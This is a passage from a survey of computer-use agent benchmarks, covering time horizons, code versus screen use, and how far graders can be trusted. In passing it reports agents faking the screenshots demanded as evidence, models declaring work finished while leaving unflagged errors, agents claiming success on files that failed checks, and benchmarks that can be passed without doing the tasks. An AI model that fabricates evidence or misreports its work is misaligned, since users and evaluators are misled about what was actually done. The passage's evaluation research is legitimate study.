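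Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and METR's average β of about 0.6, a model succeeds on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model usually takes several times less.

### METR's comparison of 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it couldn't measure how success declined with task length. It assumed the same rate of decline as for software (β = 0.6) and estimated the time horizon that would produce the published score, given how long the tasks took people.

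Time horizons for science questions, contest maths and software were between 50 and more than 200 minutes, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates, and METR judged computer use to be about two years behind. METR suggested that poor mouse control might be one reason, since OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate clicks. This explanation is less convincing for WebArena, where an agent can choose elements from a text description.

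METR considered its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain. The estimate used a borrowed β and public results from agents with different harnesses. The human times also aren't equivalent, because OSWorld timed students who were new to the software, while METR timed its software tasks on skilled professionals with about five years' experience. The same task counts as longer when the people timed are slower, so the comparison may have overstated models' ability at computer use.

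The software horizons also have problems. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which leading models were progressing in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve can't separate two possible reasons why models fail more often on longer tasks. The risk of failure may change as a task goes on, or the longer tasks may be of harder kinds. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

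### Interface horizons since then

A rough version of METR's calculation, which treats all the tasks as equally long, converts later OSWorld scores into time horizons. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the students' median time as about 112 seconds, which METR's adjustment for their failures raises to about 155. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 62.9% in October 2025 gives a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude Fable 5's 86.0% in August 2026 gives about 21 minutes. Both models had 100 steps. These horizons imply a doubling time of just under five months, close to the rates METR found in other fields.

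Software horizons also kept growing. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Computer use had advanced quickly, but if the best software horizon was about 16 hours by then, an interface horizon of 21 minutes was still about 45 times shorter.

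However, estimates become very unstable when scores are this high. Epoch AI found serious errors in roughly 10% of OSWorld's tasks. If agents fail all of those, Claude Fable 5 completed about 96% of the valid tasks, and the same formula gives a horizon of about 90 minutes instead of 21. OSWorld's median task takes two minutes, so the benchmark can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 45 minutes, so their 50% horizons were under 45 minutes. They completed none of the tasks longer than 163 minutes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an attempt must pass all of a task's checkpoints to count as complete, which is a stricter standard than most software tests apply.

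The time a task takes a person also predicts its difficulty for agents less well for interface tasks than for software tasks. The researchers called a task easy for agents if their average partial score was above 0.7, and hard if it was below 0.3. Among tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. For example, a person easily closes a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. Shen and colleagues note that people cope well with small changes in layout but may be slow at repetitive data entry, while agents can be efficient when the screen is simple and the goal explicit. A time horizon measured on interface tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks are included.

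*APPSim-Bench* (2026), a phone benchmark, measures task length by the number of steps a person needs. GPT-5's success rate falls from 43.62% on tasks of up to five steps to 31.43% on those of six to ten, and 14.07% on longer ones. GPT-5.5 leads on the shortest tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on the middle group, but the older Gemini 3 Pro leads on the longest with 33.33%. A single general ability wouldn't explain these changes in the lead, although chance could explain part of them.

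### A separate ability, a delay or faulty tests

The idea that operating an interface is a fully separate ability fits the evidence badly, because models from several companies improved on OSWorld while their exam and maths scores were also rising. If the ability were fully separate, general improvements would leave interface scores almost unchanged, only developers who trained for it specifically would make progress, and models with equal exam scores would continue to differ widely on interfaces. It remains plausible that agent work of all kinds is partly distinct from answering questions. Epoch AI's second component and Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 both support this weaker claim.

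Another possibility is that progress in computer use has only been delayed by weak vision or a lack of training data. If so, interface scores should rise as exam scores did, but later, and should rise faster once developers fix the cause of the delay. Scores on the original OSWorld fit this pattern well, rising from about 44% to 86% in little more than a year.

Vision was probably an obstacle to operating interfaces in 2024, but by 2026 it explains much less of the difficulty. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the element-locating test, OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% with GPT-6 Astra, eliminating two thirds of the errors. The gap to a perfect score on OSWorld 2.0 shrank by only a fifth. In Epoch AI's analysis, two visual tests fall on the opposite side of the second component from OSWorld, so the models that were unusually good at interfaces weren't the ones that stood out on vision.

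A lack of practice is a better explanation, and it would account for why the agents in OS-Omni do so much worse on iPhones than on Linux. OpenAI also credits GPT-6 Astra's progress on professional tasks partly to "targeted training for professional environments". Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work that links their second component to how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark measures.

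Faulty tasks would produce a different pattern, in which scores stall near the share of valid tasks and rise when the faulty ones are repaired. The leading systems have clustered at 80–90% on OSWorld, so faults may explain much of the remaining shortfall there. They can't explain most of the early gap, because later models passed the great majority of the tasks. Faults in OSWorld also don't explain the low completion rates on OSWorld 2.0, which has different tasks and its own checks.

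The scores from 2025 and 2026 best fit the view that interface skill lagged behind other abilities, and developers probably shortened the lag by training models on computer tasks. The scores don't show whether better maths and coding alone would have improved interface skill, because developers were improving everything at once. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from the training data, then checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

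## Whether the tasks need the interface at all

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above it. As with the expenses total, an agent can pass by editing the file with a few lines of Python. If many tasks allow this, the rapid rise in OSWorld scores may partly reflect better coding rather than better use of interfaces.

### How much of OSWorld a script can do

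The spreadsheet task is an example from Epoch AI's 2025 review of OSWorld. One reviewer judged whether an agent could do each task in a terminal alone, or could use a terminal and Python to avoid much of the intended clicking. A second reviewer checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some of these are terminal tasks by design, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor from the command line. In others, such as installing an extension in a code editor, one command replaces a few clicks. In a further 30%, code can replace much of the work in the graphical interface, especially for spreadsheet tasks, because Python packages can edit the files directly.

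These shares describe what an agent could do. Epoch AI didn't count how often agents actually take the shortcut, but it saw many cases among agents with code tools, which scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than agents limited to the screen. It also saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two packages for handling tables without a code tool in its harness, which is possible because an agent can open the virtual machine's terminal like any other program. Yutori's copy of the official results lists Claude Fable 5's 86.0% as a run without coding actions, but this label describes the tools in the harness and doesn't rule out using the terminal.

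Even if Claude Fable 5 had used code on all of that 45%, it would have had to pass about three quarters of the other tasks to reach 86%. But a later experiment suggests that code can do far more than Epoch AI estimated.

In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 twice on 361 OSWorld tasks, in the same environment and with the same task wording. In one run, the model worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In the other, it never saw the screen and could only run commands and code or control the browser through a programming interface. It passed 77.3% of the tasks with screenshots and 79.1% without them. It also needed about half as many turns without screenshots (14.3 on average, compared with 29.0), since a single command can replace several clicks and the new screenshots they require.

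The difference in accuracy is six or seven tasks, which is too few to show that either agent is better. The gaps for individual programs are wider, but each program has few tasks. The agent without vision did better even in the image editor GIMP, scoring 57.7% to the vision agent's 42.3%, a difference of about four tasks. The vision agent did better in the word processor, in the email program and on tasks that involve several programs.

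For this comparison, Li and colleagues replaced OSWorld's own graders with GPT-5.5, which had access to the virtual machine, the trajectory and the original grading conditions. The researchers reviewed its reasoning. GPT-5.5 accepted any route that gave the user what they wanted, including some that the original graders would have rejected. This is probably one reason the agent without vision got so far beyond 45%. The method may also have been slightly unfair to the vision agent, because the judge could miss a correct refusal of an impossible task if it appeared only on the screen.

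Most OSWorld tasks don't require an agent to see the screen. An agent limited to a mouse and keyboard still has to operate the interface unless it opens a terminal, so its score is evidence of interface skill. An agent that can write code could get the same score almost entirely through code.

### Where the screen wins and where commands win

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing agents that use graphical interfaces with agents that use command lines. It has 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including audio editors, office software and 3D design tools. Both kinds of agent receive the same instruction and starting state, and the same program grades them. The researchers rewrote instructions that listed clicks so that they described only the desired result, and removed tasks that made sense in only one kind of interface.

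The screen agents worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The command agents had to make their changes through CLI-Anything, a toolkit of ready-made commands for each program. They couldn't edit the files directly or write their own code to get around the toolkit.

The screen agents did better here. The best one, which used GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks, while the best command agent, which used the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. When both used GPT-5.4, the screen agent passed 59.1% and the command agent 24.3%. The table compares the two best agents and includes a second run of the command agent, made after the researchers repaired its toolkit.

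| Type of work | Screen (GPT-5.4) | Original commands (GPT-5.5) | Repaired commands (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
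| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| 3D design | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| All tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by what each interface makes easy. The menus and dialogs of a graphical interface already lay out much of the procedure. Commands are better when the result is a structure that an agent can describe directly. One task asks for a four-page diagram of a software system with labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command agents created these elements directly, while the screen agents had to place everything manually and ran out of steps. Another task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in the audio editor Audacity. All the screen agents did this through the program's normal menus, but all the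 command agents failed because the toolkit couldn't reliably create the labels.

Such gaps in the toolkit were common, and the original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' checks. The researchers had GPT-5.5 repair the commands until they could satisfy every check, which raised the model's success rate from 48.2% to 69.3%. Since the repairs drew on the graders' requirements, 69.3% is an optimistic estimate of what a better toolkit would achieve on new tasks. The repairs made no difference on web tasks, and scores on spreadsheets and documents fell slightly, so missing commands weren't the only problem.

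The screen agents mostly failed for other reasons. In a sample of 80 failures, the agents carried out the steps wrongly or incompletely in 61% and didn't find the right control in the rest. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 step-by-step directions for 176 of the tasks, including the menu paths. It worked about 21% faster but passed only one more task, so not knowing the procedure was a small part of the difficulty.

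The two experiments had opposite results because one restricted its command agent more than the other did. GPT-5.5 could write any code on OSWorld, whereas Zhou and colleagues limited it to a toolkit with large gaps. They warn that their results don't show how well an unrestricted agent would do.

### Office work from screenshots alone

In a December 2026 study, Artificial Analysis called browser-based office work solved. The study tested newer models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. In each task, the model gets a short brief and the Office files it has to edit. The files are in a real OneDrive folder, which the model can reach only through the browser. The model sees screenshots but gets no accessibility tree. It also can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's source, because Office draws much of its interface as an image.

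The model has 17 tools for actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, including one that sends several actions at once. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 if the model has to deliver a second file, and each has a two-hour time limit. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 98%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 97%. Most of the credit they lost was on two tasks that require following a drawn line. Claude Opus 5.5 lost roughly half the credit on those two tasks and none on the other 50. The order of the top four models depends on these two tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well they operate Office.

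Artificial Analysis found that misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of seven models. Five models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. For four of the seven, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt.

The models were instructed to finish once they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model ended by reporting that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. An attempt that scores 98% can therefore produce a budget with one wrong figure that the user has no reason to suspect.

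To find out what the browser added to the cost, Artificial Analysis repeated the tasks without it. The models received the same briefs and files, but could run code and view images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, even though some briefs still named browser actions such as Cut (Ctrl+X). The average attempt cost $0.087 instead of $0.17 for GPT-6.1 Terra, and $0.94 instead of $2.90 for Claude Opus 5.5.

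Using code saved even more on longer tasks. Artificial Analysis built 25 tasks from the banking scenario in AA-Briefcase, with a median of ten source files and between 350 and 900 turns per task. Using code cost about 80% less than using the browser for GPT-6.1 Terra and about 90% less for GPT-6 Luna.

The company tried to make the office tasks harder, including by adding difficulty until a model failed, removing shortcuts and expanding the parts that had caused failures, but these attempts didn't work. The two line-following tasks illustrate the problem, since they separate the models, but by how well the models see.

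This is strong evidence that the best models can operate these three programs, but weaker evidence that they can operate other software, because Office is so widely used that developers have good reason to train models on it. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, failed most of the iPhone tasks in OS-Omni.

### Forbidding code or allowing it

A benchmark that forbids code tests whether an agent can operate software as a person does. This matters to a company whose old booking system works only through the screen, but most people who want a finished spreadsheet care whether the agent can get the work done, which a benchmark can test by allowing code.

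Neither score can replace the other, because the gap between them varies. It was at most 3 points for the top models on the office tasks, but 35 points for GPT-5.4 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Running the same tasks both ways, as Artificial Analysis did, shows how much a score depends on code and provides the two numbers needed for Shao and colleagues' measure of distortion.

A benchmark that forbids models from using code needs a way to enforce the rule. Zhou and colleagues relied on instructions in the prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues also told OpenAI's coding agent Codex to use the test desktop only through the supplied interface, but Codex's own shell and files were in a separate sandbox. Artificial Analysis went further, supplying no code tools and making the files accessible only through the browser.

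Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark lets the agent run code and search the web, but the tasks also require information from visual files, so the agent can't succeed by processing text alone. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), the 200 tasks are based on material such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics and clinical scans, and the agent has to produce a report, spreadsheet or marked-up image. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 57% on the harder grading criteria. The tasks test vision and professional knowledge rather than the use of menus and buttons.

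### Tasks that really need the screen

Forbidding code forces the agent to use the interface even when the task doesn't require it, which can make the test artificial. WeaveBench, Li and colleagues' own benchmark, instead has 114 tasks meant to require both the screen and code. In one, the agent plays a desktop game until it sees a bug in the way objects move, then corrects the source code. In another, it notices a burst of errors on a website's monitoring page, edits the server's settings and checks the page again.

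To select the tasks, the researchers listed 19 operations that they considered possible only through the screen or only through code. A model needs the screen to see how a program displays an emoji, react in real time or adjust a colour until it looks right, and it needs code to trace a crash inside the operating system or check the internal structure of a file. Most of the tasks come from problems people had described on public forums and bug trackers.

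Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks with both channels, 3.5% with code alone and 1.8% with the screen alone. On two earlier benchmarks that offer both channels, using both scored only 3 to 5 points higher than the best reported result with one. This suggests that Li and colleagues largely succeeded in making both necessary, but the size of the drop makes their success look greater than it was. The screen-only agents failed because their screenshots filled the model's context, the limited amount of material it can process at once. A harness that condensed old screenshots might have let them continue, so their failure was partly due to the harness.

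The harness also made a large difference when both channels were available. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code but 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex.

Every task also requires screenshots as evidence, and in 11 of the 114, this is the only reason the agent needs the screen. In another task, the agent must bring 12 desktop settings into line with a company policy. In one successful attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 decided that changing them all through the settings program would be wasteful, so it changed most of them with commands and used the program mainly to take the required screenshots.

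Demanding screenshots also gives agents a reason to fake them. The prompt forbade this and let an agent skip a screenshot it couldn't take and lose a few points, but faked images were still the main cause of 17.6% of the failures by three leading models. When another grader checked only the finished work and not the trajectory, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 33.3% to 53.5%. A rule that agents must use the interface is therefore hard to enforce by inspecting only the finished work.

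Counting clicks and commands is also an unreliable way to measure how much an agent used the interface. GPT-5.5 often took screenshots and moved the mouse by typing shell commands, even though it had a tool for both. The graphical interface was involved in 33.9% of its actions when they were classified by the tool called, but in 62.9% when they were classified by what they did. On an insurance form, the typing tool couldn't enter Chinese characters, so Claude Opus 4.7 sent the keystrokes from the shell, then went back to the mouse to drag a puzzle piece into place.

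The game task is a better example to follow than the settings task. The agent has to watch the screen because that is where the bug appears, and a person fixing the game would do the same. Benchmark developers can look for similar tasks in programs where the display matters or changes while the agent works. They can then test these tasks by running a capable coding agent without the screen. If the agent still passes most of them, as one did on OSWorld, the tasks don't need the interface.

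### Software built for agents

How much interface skill matters in practice also depends on whether software continues to require it. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) defines an agent interface as a software layer designed for machines to call, with structured inputs and predictable results. For example, the agent calls an export function instead of finding an export button.

Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, studied what makes it easy for agents to use a program's software development kit (SDK), the set of functions it offers to programmers. They had agents use the SDKs of six desktop programs to attempt 255 tasks in old and new releases, changing only the release. Both models tested did better with the newest release of every program than with the oldest. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%.

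One QGIS task was to colour countries on a map by GDP, in bands of equal width. In the old release, the agent had to build eleven bands one by one, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a function that creates them all from a single width, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns. The researchers attribute such gains to functions that are easier to find and closer to what users want to do. They also say an agent should be able to read back the state it has changed, which often remained difficult in new releases.

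They then built a system that automatically creates commands for an installed program and keeps only those whose effects it can verify. On 368 tasks in eight programs, an agent using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on 68.5% through the SDKs and 74.5% through the new commands, which took about a quarter as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). These success rates are generous because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed. The study didn't test a screen agent, so it doesn't show that the commands are better than a graphical interface. On the design program FreeCAD, the agent succeeded on 77.4% of tasks with the new commands and 96.8% with the SDK, partly because the commands lacked some necessary functions.

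CLI-Anything, the toolkit that Zhou and colleagues used, scored only 17.4% in this test, and nearly all its failures were due to missing commands. The low command-line scores in *GUI vs. CLI* may therefore reflect the limits of this toolkit more than those of command lines in general.

Better access to a program's functions also doesn't eliminate false reports of success. Wu and colleagues found 581 attempts in which the agent reported success but the saved file failed the check. In at least 416 of them, the agent had inspected its result first. The models in the office tests made the same kind of error, so misreading screenshots can't be the only cause.

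Websites can offer agent interfaces too, but only if their owners build them. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compares ways for agents to use online shops, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to outside tools. Agents can use the most shops through ordinary web pages, because these require no extra work from the owners, while specialised interfaces give agents more structure. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a site states what agents may do and where they can find such an interface. Agents would still use the ordinary pages of sites that have no such interface.

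*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that interfaces people can understand will remain necessary, because people will need to supervise agents and step in when something goes wrong. This is a good reason to keep the interface, but agents don't have to work through it. They could call functions in the background while a person watches the results in the normal program. Agents are more likely to keep needing to click in software that can't be operated any other way.

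Researchers could measure how common that is. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) proposes listing the tasks users can do in a program, such as exporting a video, and checking which of them an agent can do through a structured interface. If agents can do nearly all the tasks in widely used programs this way, a benchmark that forbids code will matter mainly for older and unusual software. If many tasks can still be done only through the screen, agents will need skill with graphical interfaces for ordinary work too.

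## How far the graders can be trusted

Interface tasks are harder to mark than exam questions because they often have several correct results and several valid routes, and developers can't foresee them all. One OSWorld task is to double the line spacing of the first two paragraphs in a document. An agent that selects both paragraphs at once, rather than one at a time, also changes the empty line between them. XLANG Lab decided that the result is correct with or without that change. Another task is to join two tables, with no instruction on what to do with the second header row.

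Agents can also do things nobody asked for. If an agent buys the right laptop but adds a warranty, a grader that checks only for the laptop will pass it. Websites also change after developers write their tasks. One OSWorld task relied on a download option that speedtest.net later removed.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two requirements. A benchmark has outcome validity if its grader passes every attempt that completes the task and no others. It has task validity if agents can complete its tasks exactly when they have the ability being tested. A grader that accepts only one version of the line spacing lacks outcome validity. A task that needs a missing download option lacks task validity because even a skilled agent cannot complete it, and so does a task with a shortcut that requires no skill.

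### Four kinds of grader

Answer matching compares the agent's reply with a reference text. In one WebArena task, an agent had to find which of the ten top posts in a books forum recommended a single book. Dong and colleagues found that the grader failed the agent even though it correctly listed all five such posts. The opposite error happens when the grader only checks that the reply contains the reference text. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass this check on WebArena with an answer full of irrelevant material.

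State checks inspect the files, database or page that the agent leaves behind, and they can wrongly fail or pass an agent. OSWorld's developers marked one task, customising the background of a code editor, as impossible because the built-in settings weren't enough. Some models found an extension that did the job, but the original grader marked them wrong. ServiceNow's documentation for *WebArena-Verified*, a repaired version of WebArena, describes a task that requires the agent to retrieve data. The original grader checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, so an agent could pass without retrieving the data.

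Model judges read the record of an attempt, usually including screenshots. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The screenshot looks almost right, so a judge may pass the attempt. Judges can also be too strict. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked to write a marking scheme often add requirements that are not in the task, and then penalise agents for not meeting them.

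Human reviewers make mistakes too. Rosset and colleagues had people judge attempts and then read a model judge's reasoning. The reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after reading about a failure they had missed. Some may simply have deferred to the model. A reviewer can also be stricter than the user would be, for instance by failing an agent that reports a price of $5.95 as $6. Rosset and colleagues' guidelines allow such rounding, but other reviewers might not.

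### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues took 150 published attempts that had been graded as failures. The attempts came from OSWorld-Verified, three web benchmarks described earlier, and AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the open web. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each reviewed the actions, reasoning and screenshots of every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' verdicts. The 104 included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure.

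According to the final labels, 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7% of all verdicts) the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected its work, and in seven (4.7%) the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
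| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

WebArena's errors came from answer matching, while AssistantBench's came from agents running into broken search engines and tests designed to block bots. The sample of 24 fail verdicts from WorkArena's graders, which read records in the ServiceNow platform, contained no detected errors. But a sample of that size would contain no errors about 8% of the time even if one in ten fail verdicts were wrong. Even for all five benchmarks together, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%.

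The reviewers also disagreed with each other, which adds to the uncertainty. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, one human group judged 20.2% of the fail verdicts wrong, the other human group and GPT-5.5 each judged 13.5% wrong, and Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% wrong. Those attempts included all the difficult ones, so the reviewers probably disagreed less across the full sample.

Dong and colleagues also identified the earliest mistake that caused each of the 122 genuine failures. Bad clicks, wrong tool inputs and lost information accounted for only 13.9%, poor planning for 35.2%, and failing to notice or check the result of an action for 39.3%. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Agreement between the two models about causes was only moderate, so these shares are rougher than the error rates.

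A larger audit of one benchmark found a similar error rate. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a shortened WebArena, in four set-ups that varied the number of steps allowed and whether the agent received written guidance. People then reviewed the recorded failures and changed a fail to a pass only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They found 9 to 14 such cases per set-up, or 7.8% to 11.5% of the recorded failures.

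These errors also distorted the comparison between step budgets. Without the guidance, the agent scored 29.70% with a budget of 15 steps but 26.06% with 25, so the extra steps appeared to make it worse. After the review, the scores were 35.15% and 34.55%, a difference of one task.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Suppose a benchmark reports a success rate s. Let f be the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and g the share of recorded passes that were really failures. The true success rate is then

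s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

If 10.7% of recorded failures are actually passes, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, and every recorded pass is correct, a reported score of 20% should be about 29%, 50% should be about 55%, and 86% should be 87.5%. Leaving out the broken tasks raises the scores a little more, for example from 55% to 57%.

But both audits examined only failures, so neither can show that every pass is correct. If 10.7% of the passes were also wrong, a reported success rate of 50% would be accurate, because the false passes would cancel out the false fails. At a reported 86%, false passes would need to make up only 1.7% of recorded passes to do the same, so auditing passes becomes more important as agents improve.

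The share of fail verdicts that are wrong also changes as agents improve. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, the grader rejects all correct work on five of them. An agent able to do 40% of all tasks, including two of those five, passes 38 and fails 62, so about 3% of its recorded failures are wrong. An agent able to do 95% loses nearly five passes this way and has fewer than ten recorded failures, so about half of those failures are wrong. An error rate measured on weak agents can therefore be far too low for strong ones.

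### Model judges compared with people

A model judge is an attractive replacement for rigid checks because it can accept a solution that the developers didn't foresee. AgentRewardBench, released in 2025, tested such judges against expert labels for 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. According to Rosset and colleagues, no judge had a precision above 70%, which means that experts judged at least 30% of the attempts that each judge passed to be failures. Experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. The benchmark also showed that rule-based graders can under-report success, as Gan and colleagues note.

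Even expert labels depend on the grading standard. Using their own guidelines, Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's experts had labeled successful and judged eight of them to be failures.

In their main study, Rosset and colleagues compared three judges with human verdicts: the judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites; WebJudge, from Online-Mind2Web; and their own Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier writes its marking scheme before seeing the attempt, then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each requirement and checks separately for unrequested side effects. It gives one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got the result, so an agent stopped by a login wall can do well on the first and fail the second.

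The table covers the verdicts on whether the user got the result. The first figure in each pair is for the in-house sample of 140 attempts, and the second is for a sample of 106 attempts labelled by outside reviewers.

| Judge and model | Human-failed attempts that it passed | Human-passed attempts that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
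| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

A stronger model made the older judges much less likely to pass bad work but more likely to reject good work. The Universal Verifier had almost no false passes in the in-house sample, but its designers had tuned it on that sample, so its 8% false-pass rate in the outside sample is a fairer estimate. It also rejected nearly a third of the attempts that people passed. Overall, it agreed with the outside reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately.

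The choice of judge can change a score by about 20 points. An agent using GPT-5 had a success rate of 90.6% on WebVoyager with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. On Online-Mind2Web the figures were 62.0% and 48.6%. The lower figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth, because the Universal Verifier rejects a lot of good work.

In a direct comparison, checks of the final state agreed with people more often than a model judge did. Wei and colleagues built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, with graders that read the programs' data. On a sample of 120 attempts, these graders agreed with people on 113, and the model judge agreed on 95. The model judge was especially unreliable when success depended on terminal output that had scrolled out of view.

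However, the comparison favoured state checks because the researchers had excluded 17 tasks with at least one requirement that program data couldn't check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right two boxes. A model judge may be the best automatic option for such tasks, though *CUARewardBench* (2025) reports weak visual reasoning, among other faults, in judges of desktop work. It proposes combining several judges to make verdicts more reliable.

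The state checks also had errors at first. After the graders had passed ordinary software tests, Wei and colleagues ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the graders' verdicts with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the grader was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of these errors, and the graders' agreement with people on the sample of 120 rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. Comparing verdicts this way can miss errors that the grader and the model share.

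### Scoring without doing the task

Audits have found benchmarks on which an agent could score without doing the tasks. The airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes requests that company rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to leave the booking alone, so an agent that did nothing passed those tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38%, compared with 35% for one using GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could in principle score 100% without solving anything, because the developers hadn't fully separated the agent from the grading material.

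Zhu and colleagues compiled a three-part checklist from such problems and from good practice in other benchmarks. For task validity, developers should reset the environment between tasks, keep answers out of the agent's reach and show that each task can be solved, ideally with a program that solves it. They should also investigate odd results, such as an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks.

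The outcome part has different criteria for each type of grader. Answer matching should accept equivalent wordings but not a reply that lists every possible answer. State checks should accept every valid final state and check that the agent didn't change things it should have left alone. Developers who use a model judge should provide evidence of its accuracy. The third part covers reporting, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and the scores of trivial agents.

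The researchers applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Correcting the faults in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark built with the checklist in mind. The agent being tested never has access to the final test data. A second agent calculates the score with a standard program, and a third inspects the record for attempts to game the evaluation. The developers checked the third agent against human judgement. These measures make undeserved scores less likely, but they add another model judge that can make mistakes.

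### The repair of OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months, and a team of around ten people took roughly two months to address them for OSWorld-Verified.

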